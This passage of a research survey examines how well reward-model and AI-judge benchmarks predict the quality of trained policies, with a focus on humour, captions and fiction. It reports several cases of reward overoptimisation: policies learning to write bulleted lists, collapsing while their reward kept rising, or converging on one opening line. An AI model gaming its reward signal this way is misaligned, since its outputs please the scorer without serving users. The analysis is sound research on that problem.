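Here $x$ is the distance from the starting policy, $k$ the largest distance measured, $f$ the fitted curve for true quality and $g$ the curve for the reward model's score. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Measuring $\gamma$ took over 500,000 model outputs per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less computation would be valuable. The table shows how well some of the designs predicted $\gamma$ for one of the policies. The last column is $r^2$, the squared correlation between test scores and $\gamma$.

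| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

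RewardBench's mathematics section uses the design in the first row. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the machine-written rewrites averaged 407. A reward model could therefore do well or badly on the human solutions because of a length bias, regardless of how well it judges mathematics. A humour test that pairs professional comedians' jokes with a chatbot's would have the same flaw, since a reward model might only learn to recognise the chatbot's style.

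In the rows with several wrong solutions, a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all of them. This resembles best-of-N, where one overrated bad answer is enough to spoil the result. Three answers from different models also worked far better than three versions of the same answer.

The design that best predicted $\gamma$ was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ but 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark around a single measure of overoptimisation. The advice is sensible, but with only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

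*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* keeps the pairs but changes the scoring, weighting each wrong ranking by the harm it is expected to do in policy-gradient training. Its versions of accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the performance of trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Generative reward models explain their choices, so researchers can also check their reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the more comforting of two replies, but only because that reply has a bulleted list, so a policy trained by this judge would learn to write lists.

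Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether a judge's reasons matched it. Their "fidelity score" is the share of pairs in which the judge gets both the label and the reasons right. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, one of the three, RRM-32B's reasons failed the check in 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B's in 40%. When each judge supplied the reward for PPO training, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

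Across all the judges, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policy's average score, while the fidelity score, which checks the judges' reasons, had a correlation of 0.95. The calculation appears to rest on only seven judges, with accuracies between about 73% and 76%. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of fidelity's advantage comes from one failed run. Predicting such failures would be very useful, but one example cannot show that the fidelity score does so reliably.

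Some of the other runs don't fit the theory well. Ordinary training on labels raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with it still scored slightly better, 59.4 against 59.1. Training that also rewarded good reasons raised both accuracy and fidelity and produced the best policy, at 61.7.

This check would be difficult to apply to humour. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini was told which answer had won and then generated a reason for it. A language model could do the same for a pair of jokes, but readers often can't say why they laughed, and two people may like the same joke for different reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but argue that strong models mostly give the same one. Their evidence comes from general chatbot benchmarks, where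 a factual error or a missed instruction often determines which answer wins.

### Individual tastes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around what particular users want. Each of its 2,830 pairs consists of two answers to a question about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. The preferred answer covers points that matter to the user who asked, and the rejected one avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the rejected ones an average of only about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs.

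The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. In the main tests, reward models received the question and the answers but no information about the user. They could beat chance because many personal wishes overlap with what most people want. When Gemini was given the user's requirements, its accuracy rose to at least 97.8%.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to guide a policy with half a billion parameters. A larger language model scored the policy's outputs against each user's requirements. The Spearman rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two versions of an older benchmark of personal preferences, the correlation was at most 0.14. With only six reward models, a random ranking would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time,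 and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

These figures depend heavily on one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B. It was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, but the policy trained with it was the second best, close in quality to the one trained with the most accurate reward model. Leaving out InternLM2-1.8B raises the rank correlation for PPO from 0.37 to 0.90. Two of the six PPO policies were worse than the untrained model, including one trained with a reward model that was 66% accurate. The runs had no KL penalty, which may have made such failures more likely.

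Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, which gives an error of about 3 points. This makes the accuracy figures reliable, but not the correlation, which is calculated from only six reward models.

### How much a few reward models can show

The standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation gives these rough 95% intervals:

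| Comparison | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *RewardBench 2*, PPO, matched models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO, human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO, best test design | 14 | 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Lai and colleagues, PPO, label accuracy | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
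| Lai and colleagues, PPO, fidelity | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO, rank correlation | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the reward models are independent when many share a base model or training data, and they don't account for the search for the best metric or test design. None of these studies trained policies on as many as 29 reward models, which is about the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level.

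The range of accuracy matters here too, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. *RewardBench 2* widens the range by including reversed-label models, which no developer would consider using. The nine matched models are more informative about the choices developers make, although their correlation is very uncertain.

### Tests of the trained policies

The results also depend on the tasks used to test the trained policies. None of these studies reports a separate score for jokes or stories, though the Chatbot Arena users in the study by Frick and colleagues may well have asked for some. The arts questions in *Personalized RewardBench* are about the arts, and a model can answer them without producing any art. *PRMB* (2026) also moves away from mathematics and code, using counselling dialogues instead. It automatically measures how similar each best-of-16 choice is to a counsellor's reference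 response. Applied to humour, such a measure would penalise a new joke for differing from the reference joke.

Averages over many skills can also hide the effect of a reward model on open-ended writing. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the six policies with published results differed by only 4 points on competition mathematics problems, from 73.7 to 77.7. They ranged from 79.4 to 92.6 on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and from 46.6 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard, another general test. The starting model scored 72.8 and 26.5 on those two tests. The choice of reward model made a larger difference where the starting policy had more room to improve. That may also be true of humour, in which case the plateau in *RewardBench 2* would be a poor guide to how much a better judge of jokes could improve a policy.

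## How accurately models predict taste in humour and writing

Reward models and other automated judges have scored from below chance to 82% on tests using captions, jokes and stories. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even a perfect judge would score below 100% on some of the tests. The best possible score depends on how much readers disagree and how many of them contributed to each label.

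### The highest accuracy a judge can reach

If 60% of readers prefer caption A to caption B, a judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, which is the best any judge can do without knowing something about the reader. If a share $p$ of readers prefers one item of a pair, the ceiling on accuracy for that pair is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. On a test with equal numbers of pairs that split readers 60–40, 70–30 and 90–10, the average ceiling is 73%. The 65% reward model in the joke-writing example would be only 8 points below that ceiling, and the 75% model could reach its score only by luck.

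The highest accuracy a model can reach rises when each label combines several readers' choices, because a majority is more likely than a single reader to pick the more popular item.

| Readers per label | 60–40 pairs | 70–30 pairs | 90–10 pairs | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 73% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 97% | 80% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | over 99% | 89% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

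The readers disagree as much in the bottom row as in the top one. A judge that scores 99% against labels from 101 readers still matches the next individual reader only 73% of the time.

The rate at which two readers agree gives a rough idea of the ceiling. They make the same choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which averages 64% over the three kinds of pair. This is lower than 73% because a judge that always sides with the majority disagrees with fewer people than a typical reader does. In general, if two readers agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the ceiling for predicting one reader lies between

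$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With 70% agreement between readers, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%. The upper value applies if readers split in the same proportion on every pair, and the lower one if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A judge with information about the individual reader can do better, as Gemini did when Ma and colleagues gave it each user's requirements.

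### What the labels record

The largest public set of humour ratings for a single task comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. Visitors to the rating site mark each caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average rating is 1.21, and the ten best captions in each contest average 1.82, a little below "somewhat funny".

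An algorithm shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% received about 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible with such a low average, and the true averages of two captions differ by 0.05. The better caption gets the higher average rating about 98% of the time with 821 ratings each, but only 74% of the time with 85. The highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach is therefore much lower on a test made of middling captions than on one made of top captions.

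For fiction, the best-known source is LitBench, the set of Reddit stories that Raychev and colleagues used to train their gold model. It contains 43,827 pairs, according to Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *StoryAlign*. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Correctness* that upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing. For example, an early story in a thread can collect votes before its rivals appear. A judge that reads only the text can't account for timing, so its highest possible accuracy isn't guaranteed to be near 100%, even on stories with many votes.

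Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected many more real-world judgements of this kind for *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset covers seven fields, from mathematics to humour, and includes 76 million upvotes on 384,000 jokes. It also includes decisions by editors and judges, such as which entries won a humour contest. These decisions may reflect quite different tastes from the votes.

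By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* uses a few trained annotators. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including "Funny". Twenty language models wrote the texts. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored them from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative), and a pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. That rule excludes few pairs except those with tied scores. The team also removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. But the lengths of the preferred English texts still varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so length may not be fully controlled.

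Xia and colleagues built a story benchmark, StoryRMB, with 1,133 items. Each has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Four language models ranked the candidate stories, and people checked the results or, when the models strongly disagreed, ranked the stories themselves. The labels therefore partly reflect the models' rankings, which could help other language models score well.

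### Ranking captions and punchlines

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), an early test with *New Yorker* captions, paired a successful caption with another entry for the same cartoon. The language models read a description of the cartoon instead of seeing it. For comparison, three people, two of them co-authors, judged a sample of the pairs. The results below include a later update with GPT-4.

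| Judge | Crowd's favourites | Editors' favourites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with five examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3, trained on the task | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| T5, trained on captions without the cartoon | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |

The three people predicted the crowd's preferences well, but they predicted the editors' preferences no better than a model given no information about the cartoon. Hessel and colleagues point out that human accuracy isn't an upper bound here, since the labels come from other people, whose tastes may differ. The T5 result also suggests that a caption's wording alone carries a fair amount of information about its success, regardless of whether the joke fits the picture.

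Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by asking judges to compare captions from the top ten with captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009, which are still in about the top fifth of a typical contest. Paid crowd workers picked the higher-ranked caption 61% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 67%. When the judges compared all ten captions from each group at once, the workers scored 58% and GPT-4 Turbo 77.5%. Robert Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* and a co-author of the paper, scored 94%.

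The workers' 61% probably measures disagreement among readers more than the workers' skill. If each worker reported a personal preference, and the workers shared the tastes of the magazine's raters, the typical pair splits readers about 61–39, and no judge could predict one worker's choices much better than that. But the rankings come from many ratings, so a judge that understands the audience can match them far more often, as Mankoff did. He is only one person, but his score shows that the rankings are predictable and that GPT-4 Turbo scored far below what is possible.

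Newer tests ask for the funniest of ten options, with a chance level of 10%, so their scores look much lower. They can be roughly converted into pairwise accuracy. If a judge picks the right answer from $k$ options with probability $q$, the wrong options are equally attractive to it, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1/q-1}{k-1}}$$

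*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 200 such caption questions. GPT-4o did best with 23%, equivalent to about 73% on pairs. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, scored 20% and 16%. On a difficult arithmetic task in the same benchmark, o3-mini scored 73% and GPT-4o only 5.5%, so the training that greatly improved arithmetic did little for captions. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points, and all these models are now old.

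In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the party game *Cards Against Humanity*. A player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) replayed 4,947 rounds from an online version of the game. They chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, equivalent to roughly 57% to 66% accuracy when choosing between two cards.

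Always choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds, without reading the sentence, did better, matching the player 19.1% of the time. A small statistical model trained on players' choices reached 19.8%. Only one player saw each hand, so it's impossible to tell whether 20% is close to the best possible score. But the language models were clearly missing something that past choices reveal. None of the five had special training on these players' choices. A later section covers models that learned from human ratings, including the caption judge in a 2026 thesis from Chalmers University of Technology.

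### Judging stories and other writing

On WritingPreferenceBench, four standard reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts this with the 95% that reward models have reached on RewardBench and describes a drop of 42 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because the 95% is a leading score and the 52.7% is an average. One of the four models is a mathematics reward model, an unlikely choice for judging fiction. Its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The table shows some of the other results.

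| Judge | Type | English, all genres | English, "Funny" | Chinese, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard reward model | 62.6% | 64.9% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard reward model | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 54.4% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 59.0% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 72.9% | 73.3% |
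| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General language model | 65.7% | 58.5% | 62.7% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | General language model | 68.7% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | General language model | 48.1% | 41.0% | 42.0% |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 81.8% accuracy that judging taste may require a reward model to reason before it answers. The other results don't support this very well. The two other reasoning reward models did no better than RM-Mistral-7B in English, and o3, which also reasons at length, scored below chance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead may be due to something else, perhaps its base model or training data. Its score still shows that at least 81.8% accuracy is possible on the English pairs.

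Humour was harder than average for most of the judges. The 14 general language models averaged 49% on the English "Funny" pairs, no better than chance. The paper also reports that accuracy varied widely between genres. One reward model scored 18% on Chinese poetry and another scored 82%, but nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it has only 11 pairs. The two models would then have judged two and nine pairs correctly.

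General reward models also did badly on StoryRMB. Two Skywork reward models picked the preferred story 31% and 33% of the time, equivalent to 57% and 59% on pairs. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their gold reward, scored 49.7%, or about 75% on pairs. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 18.7%, below chance. Frick and colleagues, however, had found that a reward model of that size and family made a chatbot more popular with users. Success with general chat is evidently a poor predictor of how well a reward model judges fiction. Among general language models, GPT-4o did best with 66.3%.

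Xia and colleagues assembled about 100,000 story preference pairs and used them to train two reward models, both called StoryReward. Training raised the better model, built on Qwen3-8B, from 53.5% to 75.0% on StoryRMB, equivalent to about 90% on pairs. Only about 6,000 of the training pairs compare two stories written by people, with readership as the label. In another 30,000, a language model rewrote a human story to make it worse, for example by changing the ending. Language models labelled about half the training pairs and many of the benchmark's items, so part of the improvement may come from learning what language models prefer.

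Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of readers' shared taste written criteria can capture. They compared judges that score texts against such criteria with a model trained directly on the texts and the real-world choices. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria accounted for 61% to 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict, compared with at least 85% in programming, mathematics, journalism and law. Taste in humour was easier to put into words than taste in creative writing, but hard to check with a program. These percentages leave out personal taste, which neither the judges nor the trained model can predict.

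### How far people agree about jokes

The most direct comparison of human and model judgements is in *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), which ranked nine language models by their jokes about news headlines and other prompts. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged the jokes. To check these judges, three master's students independently rated 90 pairs in which both jokes counted as funny.

Ajayi and Mitra report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.42 among all three students, 0.33 to 0.45 between any two of them, and 0.43 to 0.46 between the Llama judge and individual students. If the calculation treats each pair as a choice between two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.42 means that two students agreed on about 71% of pairs. The highest possible accuracy in predicting one student's labels would then be between 71% and 82%, and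 the Llama judge, at about 72%, would be at most 10 points below it.

That conversion is uncertain because Ajayi and Mitra coded each vote as the name of the winning model. If the formula estimated chance agreement from all nine names, the expected rate would be only about one in nine. But each student chose between two jokes, so students choosing at random would agree half the time and get an alpha of about 0.44. The reported agreement would then be no better than chance. In the full tournament, the two automated judges agreed on 82.9% of comparisons with an alpha of 0.66, which fits chance agreement calculated from two options, so the higher estimate is more likely.

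The selection of pairs probably explains much of the difference between this near-human agreement and the poor results of general language models on the "Funny" pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. Many of the 90 pairs behind the 71% figure deliberately matched a strong model against a weak one, so one joke was often noticeably better. With so few pairs, that figure could also be off by about 10 points in either direction.

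People from different audiences can disagree much more than the three students did. Zhang and colleagues had six crowd workers and Mankoff compare captions by Claude 3 Opus with the top ten human captions from each contest. The workers preferred Claude's captions 35% of the time, and Mankoff only 1.6%. Humour aside, he also found the human captions better phrased and more concise. A model that predicted the workers' preferences perfectly would therefore predict Mankoff's poorly, so a team needs to decide whose taste its reward model should predict before it can define accuracy.

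### What raises a score besides quality

Judges of stories tend to favour fluent prose, which a policy can easily learn to write. Xia and colleagues sorted their items by the main difference between the preferred story and the others. GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73% of the time when that difference was fluency and 64% when it was creativity. Existing reward models were also much less accurate when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models. A policy trained on such a reward model gets little reward for writing more like a human author.

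Length can mislead a judge too. In an example from Ajayi and Mitra, Llama 3.3 70B rated 15 jokes for a headline about body wipes from 0 to 100. Two rambling jokes of over 160 words tied for the top score of 87, while a shorter one with a pun on experts "weighing in" got 62. This is one example and depends on the authors' own sense of humour, but it matches Mankoff's complaint that models' captions are too wordy.

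Rating scales caused a more basic problem in the same study. When the Llama judge scored four aspects of each joke, 88.5% of the combined scores were exactly 70 out of 100. For 31% of headlines, every joke got the same score, so those prompts would give GRPO no training signal. Asking for a single score from 1 to 20 hardly helped, as 83% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. Ajayi and Mitra therefore switched to pairwise comparisons, but their first version produced ties about 62% of the time.

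Some judges may also favour their own jokes. In a small pilot, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each preferred their own joke in 35 of 40 comparisons (87.5%). This is weak evidence of self-preference for GPT-5, because the Llama judge also preferred GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, which won only 63% of its comparisons under the Llama judge.

In *Cards Against LLMs*, the models' choices depended partly on the order of the cards, even though it was random. DeepSeek picked the third card unusually often and Grok the last. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions more often than people did (31% to 40% of their picks, against 21%), and all five chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. A card's position and topic alone, without the sentence it was meant to complete, predicted 36% of Grok's choices.

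Pairs of models picked the same card 21% to 45% of the time, more often than any model matched the human player. These shared preferences limit what a team can gain by combining several judges.

A scorer trained on human votes avoids some of these problems but inherits others from the voters. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) trained a humour scorer on upvotes from Reddit's joke forum. They had six language models complete 10,000 jokes, five times each, and kept the highest-scoring completion (best-of-five sampling). Among the completions they kept, more stereotyped jokes scored up to 7% higher on average. More toxic jokes also tended to score higher, by as much as 20% for one model.

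The scorer may be right that the forum's users prefer such jokes. Dogra and colleagues also studied satirical headlines written by language models and rated by people. Going by their percentages, 25 of the 117 headlines that people found funny were stereotyped (21%), compared with 21 of the 158 that they didn't find funny (13%). This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a more accurate model of this audience would push a policy further towards stereotypes, and that preference would raise the model's score on a test of accuracy.

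### From votes on human writing to one policy's outputs

During training, a reward model has to rank several outputs from the same policy, and these resemble each other more than contest entries do. Zhang and colleagues measured how much captions for the same cartoon differ in meaning. Groups of ten human captions scored about 0.75, whether they came from the top or the middle of the ranking. Groups of captions by GPT-4o scored 0.58, and those by Mistral 7B scored 0.53.

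If the quality of GPT-4o's captions also varied less, in the same proportion, a judge's accuracy would fall from 75% to about 71% under the random-error model described earlier in this report. Readers probably also split more evenly on pairs that are closer in quality, which lowers the maximum accuracy possible when predicting any one reader's choice. Training can narrow the range of quality further as the policy stops producing its worst jokes and settles into a style.

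Some of what a judge learns from votes may also be useless for comparing one policy's outputs. Human entries differ in spelling, effort and knowledge of the community's running jokes, and a judge can predict votes well from these differences. A competent language model's outputs are all spelled correctly and show similar effort. The judge may never have had to learn the differences that remain, such as whether a punchline surprises the reader. A policy may also have habits that human entrants lack, such as explaining the joke, and votes on human jokes contain little information about how readers would react to these habits.

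The texts in WritingPreferenceBench are all machine-written, but they come from 20 different models, so a judge can score higher by recognising which models write better. HumorRank's 90 pairs have the same limitation. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots was almost useless for predicting how well it would train a policy.

Xia and colleagues tested StoryReward under conditions closer to those of training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked all 16. Several reward models each picked a story, and when StoryReward's pick was compared with another model's, it was the worse one less than 30% of the time. This is good evidence that StoryReward can select among one policy's stories better than general reward models can. But Llama had not been trained on StoryReward's scores, so it had no chance to learn what StoryReward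 overrates.

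## Training runs in creative writing

Xia and colleagues used StoryReward in their test only to select stories, not to train a policy. Raychev and colleagues did train policies on their judges' verdicts, in the most detailed study of such training in fiction. The more accurate type of judge usually produced the worse policy, at least as measured by their gold judge.

### From Reddit votes to trained policies

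Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, showing it each pair in both orders. The judge matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and smaller Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on those labels. Each size came in two versions. The answer-only judge reads two stories and outputs A or B, and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict, and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded verdicts that matched the gold label.

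These judges supplied the preferences for training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them twice, once in each order. The trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts disagreed. The main runs lasted about 460 steps and used almost 90,000 prompts.

To follow quality during training, Raychev and colleagues had each policy write stories for a fixed set of prompts every ten steps. The gold judge compared stories from different snapshots, and the wins and losses determined each snapshot's Elo rating, a scale best known from chess. It is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

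$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A 100-point rating lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. The fit sets one reference rating to zero and chooses the others to make the recorded results as probable as possible. Ratings are therefore comparable only within one pool of contestants. When the answer-only judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the peak rating was 961 in one pool and 1,488 in another.

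### Reasoning and answer-only judges

The reasoning judge matched the gold labels more often than the answer-only judge at every size. The table shows the results of training the same policy with each kind of judge. A positive lead means the answer-only judge produced the better policy.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (95% interval) | Implied win rate | Lead averaged over five best snapshots |
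|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% | 94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% | 24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% | 159 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% | 141 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% | 25 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% | 193 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% | 243 |

The answer-only judges gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. If the two kinds of judge were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The settings are also not independent, since four of them use judges of the same size and all eight rely on one gold judge.

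The intervals cover random variation in the recorded comparisons but not in training, and each result comes from a single run. Ratings also sometimes jumped sharply between snapshots, in one run from 414 to 542 in ten steps. A peak is the highest of about 47 such ratings, so it is inflated when a run's ratings are erratic. Averaging the five best snapshots reduces this problem and gave the same seven-to-one pattern, with a mean lead of 107 points.

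Raychev and colleagues also compared versions of a single reasoning judge, saved at different stages of the judge's training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. Training with the 79.2% version produced a better policy than training with the 82.3% version. These versions used the same answer format, so format can't explain the reversal. But their accuracy differs by only about 31 pairs in every 1,000, and with one policy run per version, the result could easily be due to chance.

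Reward variance can't explain these results directly, because online DPO ignores score gaps. A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of judge make different mistakes. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better story over the worse one, measured against the reference model. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong verdict changes the gradient of the loss on that pair by

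$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The size and direction of $\nabla\Delta$ differ from pair to pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions if they get different pairs wrong. Discarding contradictory verdicts adds another difference, because it in effect leaves each judge with its own set of training pairs.

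Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning judges may also have learned unreliable arguments. GRPO rewarded a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning behind it, so a judge could learn arguments that gave the right labels for Reddit stories but failed on the policy's stories.

One reasoning judge produced a clear case of overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating of the policy trained on it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. That fall means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version to the later one in about 85% of comparisons. Across the eight settings, policies trained on reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained on answer-only judges.

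### Larger and better-trained judges

In these experiments, the more accurate version of each type of judge produced a policy with a higher peak rating. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and its policy peaked at 803, against 542 with the untrained judge. Training also made answer-only judges much more accurate, and the peaks were 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. The trained reasoning judge's policy was still ahead of the untrained judge's policy at step 450 but had fallen slightly behind by step 460.

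Larger judges, which tend to predict labels better, also generally trained better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best snapshots averaged 1,467 for the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 1,513 for the 8-billion one and 1,630 for the 14-billion one. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,488 and 1,437). A curve fitted to all 16 runs associates each doubling of judge size with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, both more than the average advantage of answer-only judges over reasoning ones. As in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, large differences between judges predicted policy quality more reliably than small ones.

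The best length of training depended on the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, so a team that moves to a larger policy but keeps the same judge may need to stop training earlier.

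In a set of runs with an answer-only judge, weakening the pull towards the reference model by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy had apparently stayed too close to its starting point to improve much.

### How much the gold judge can establish

The two kinds of judge differ in both training method and answer format, so the experiment can't determine whether reasoning itself does any harm.

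The gold judge may also have favoured policies trained with the answer-only judges because, like them, it is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the original Qwen3 models' preferences when stories are unlike those in the training data. If the gold judge and the answer-only judges do this in similar ways, a policy could score higher with both without writing better stories, and the Elo ratings can't rule this out.

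A small check with a different judge supports the suspicion. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model with its own list of criteria, compared the best stories from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts. It preferred those from answer-only training 42 times and those from training with reasoning judges 38 times. With the 4-billion-parameter judges, answer-only training won 17 of 40 comparisons, while the gold ratings imply about 27. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, it won 25 of 40, while the gold ratings imply 33. Qwen3-235B thus found a much smaller advantage for answer-only training than the gold ratings imply, or none, though it isn't fully independent because it also belongs to the Qwen3 family.

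No human readers judged any of the trained policies' stories, but one result suggests they might have been unimpressed. When the policy and its answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak rating opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for the same prompt can hardly correct this, because a line that opens both stories can't affect the verdict, so training doesn't discourage it.

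### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

People evaluated the results of *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reasoned comparison of each pair, and the team kept the roughly 1,400 in which Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on these comparisons, then used GRPO to train them on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs where several leading language models agreed.

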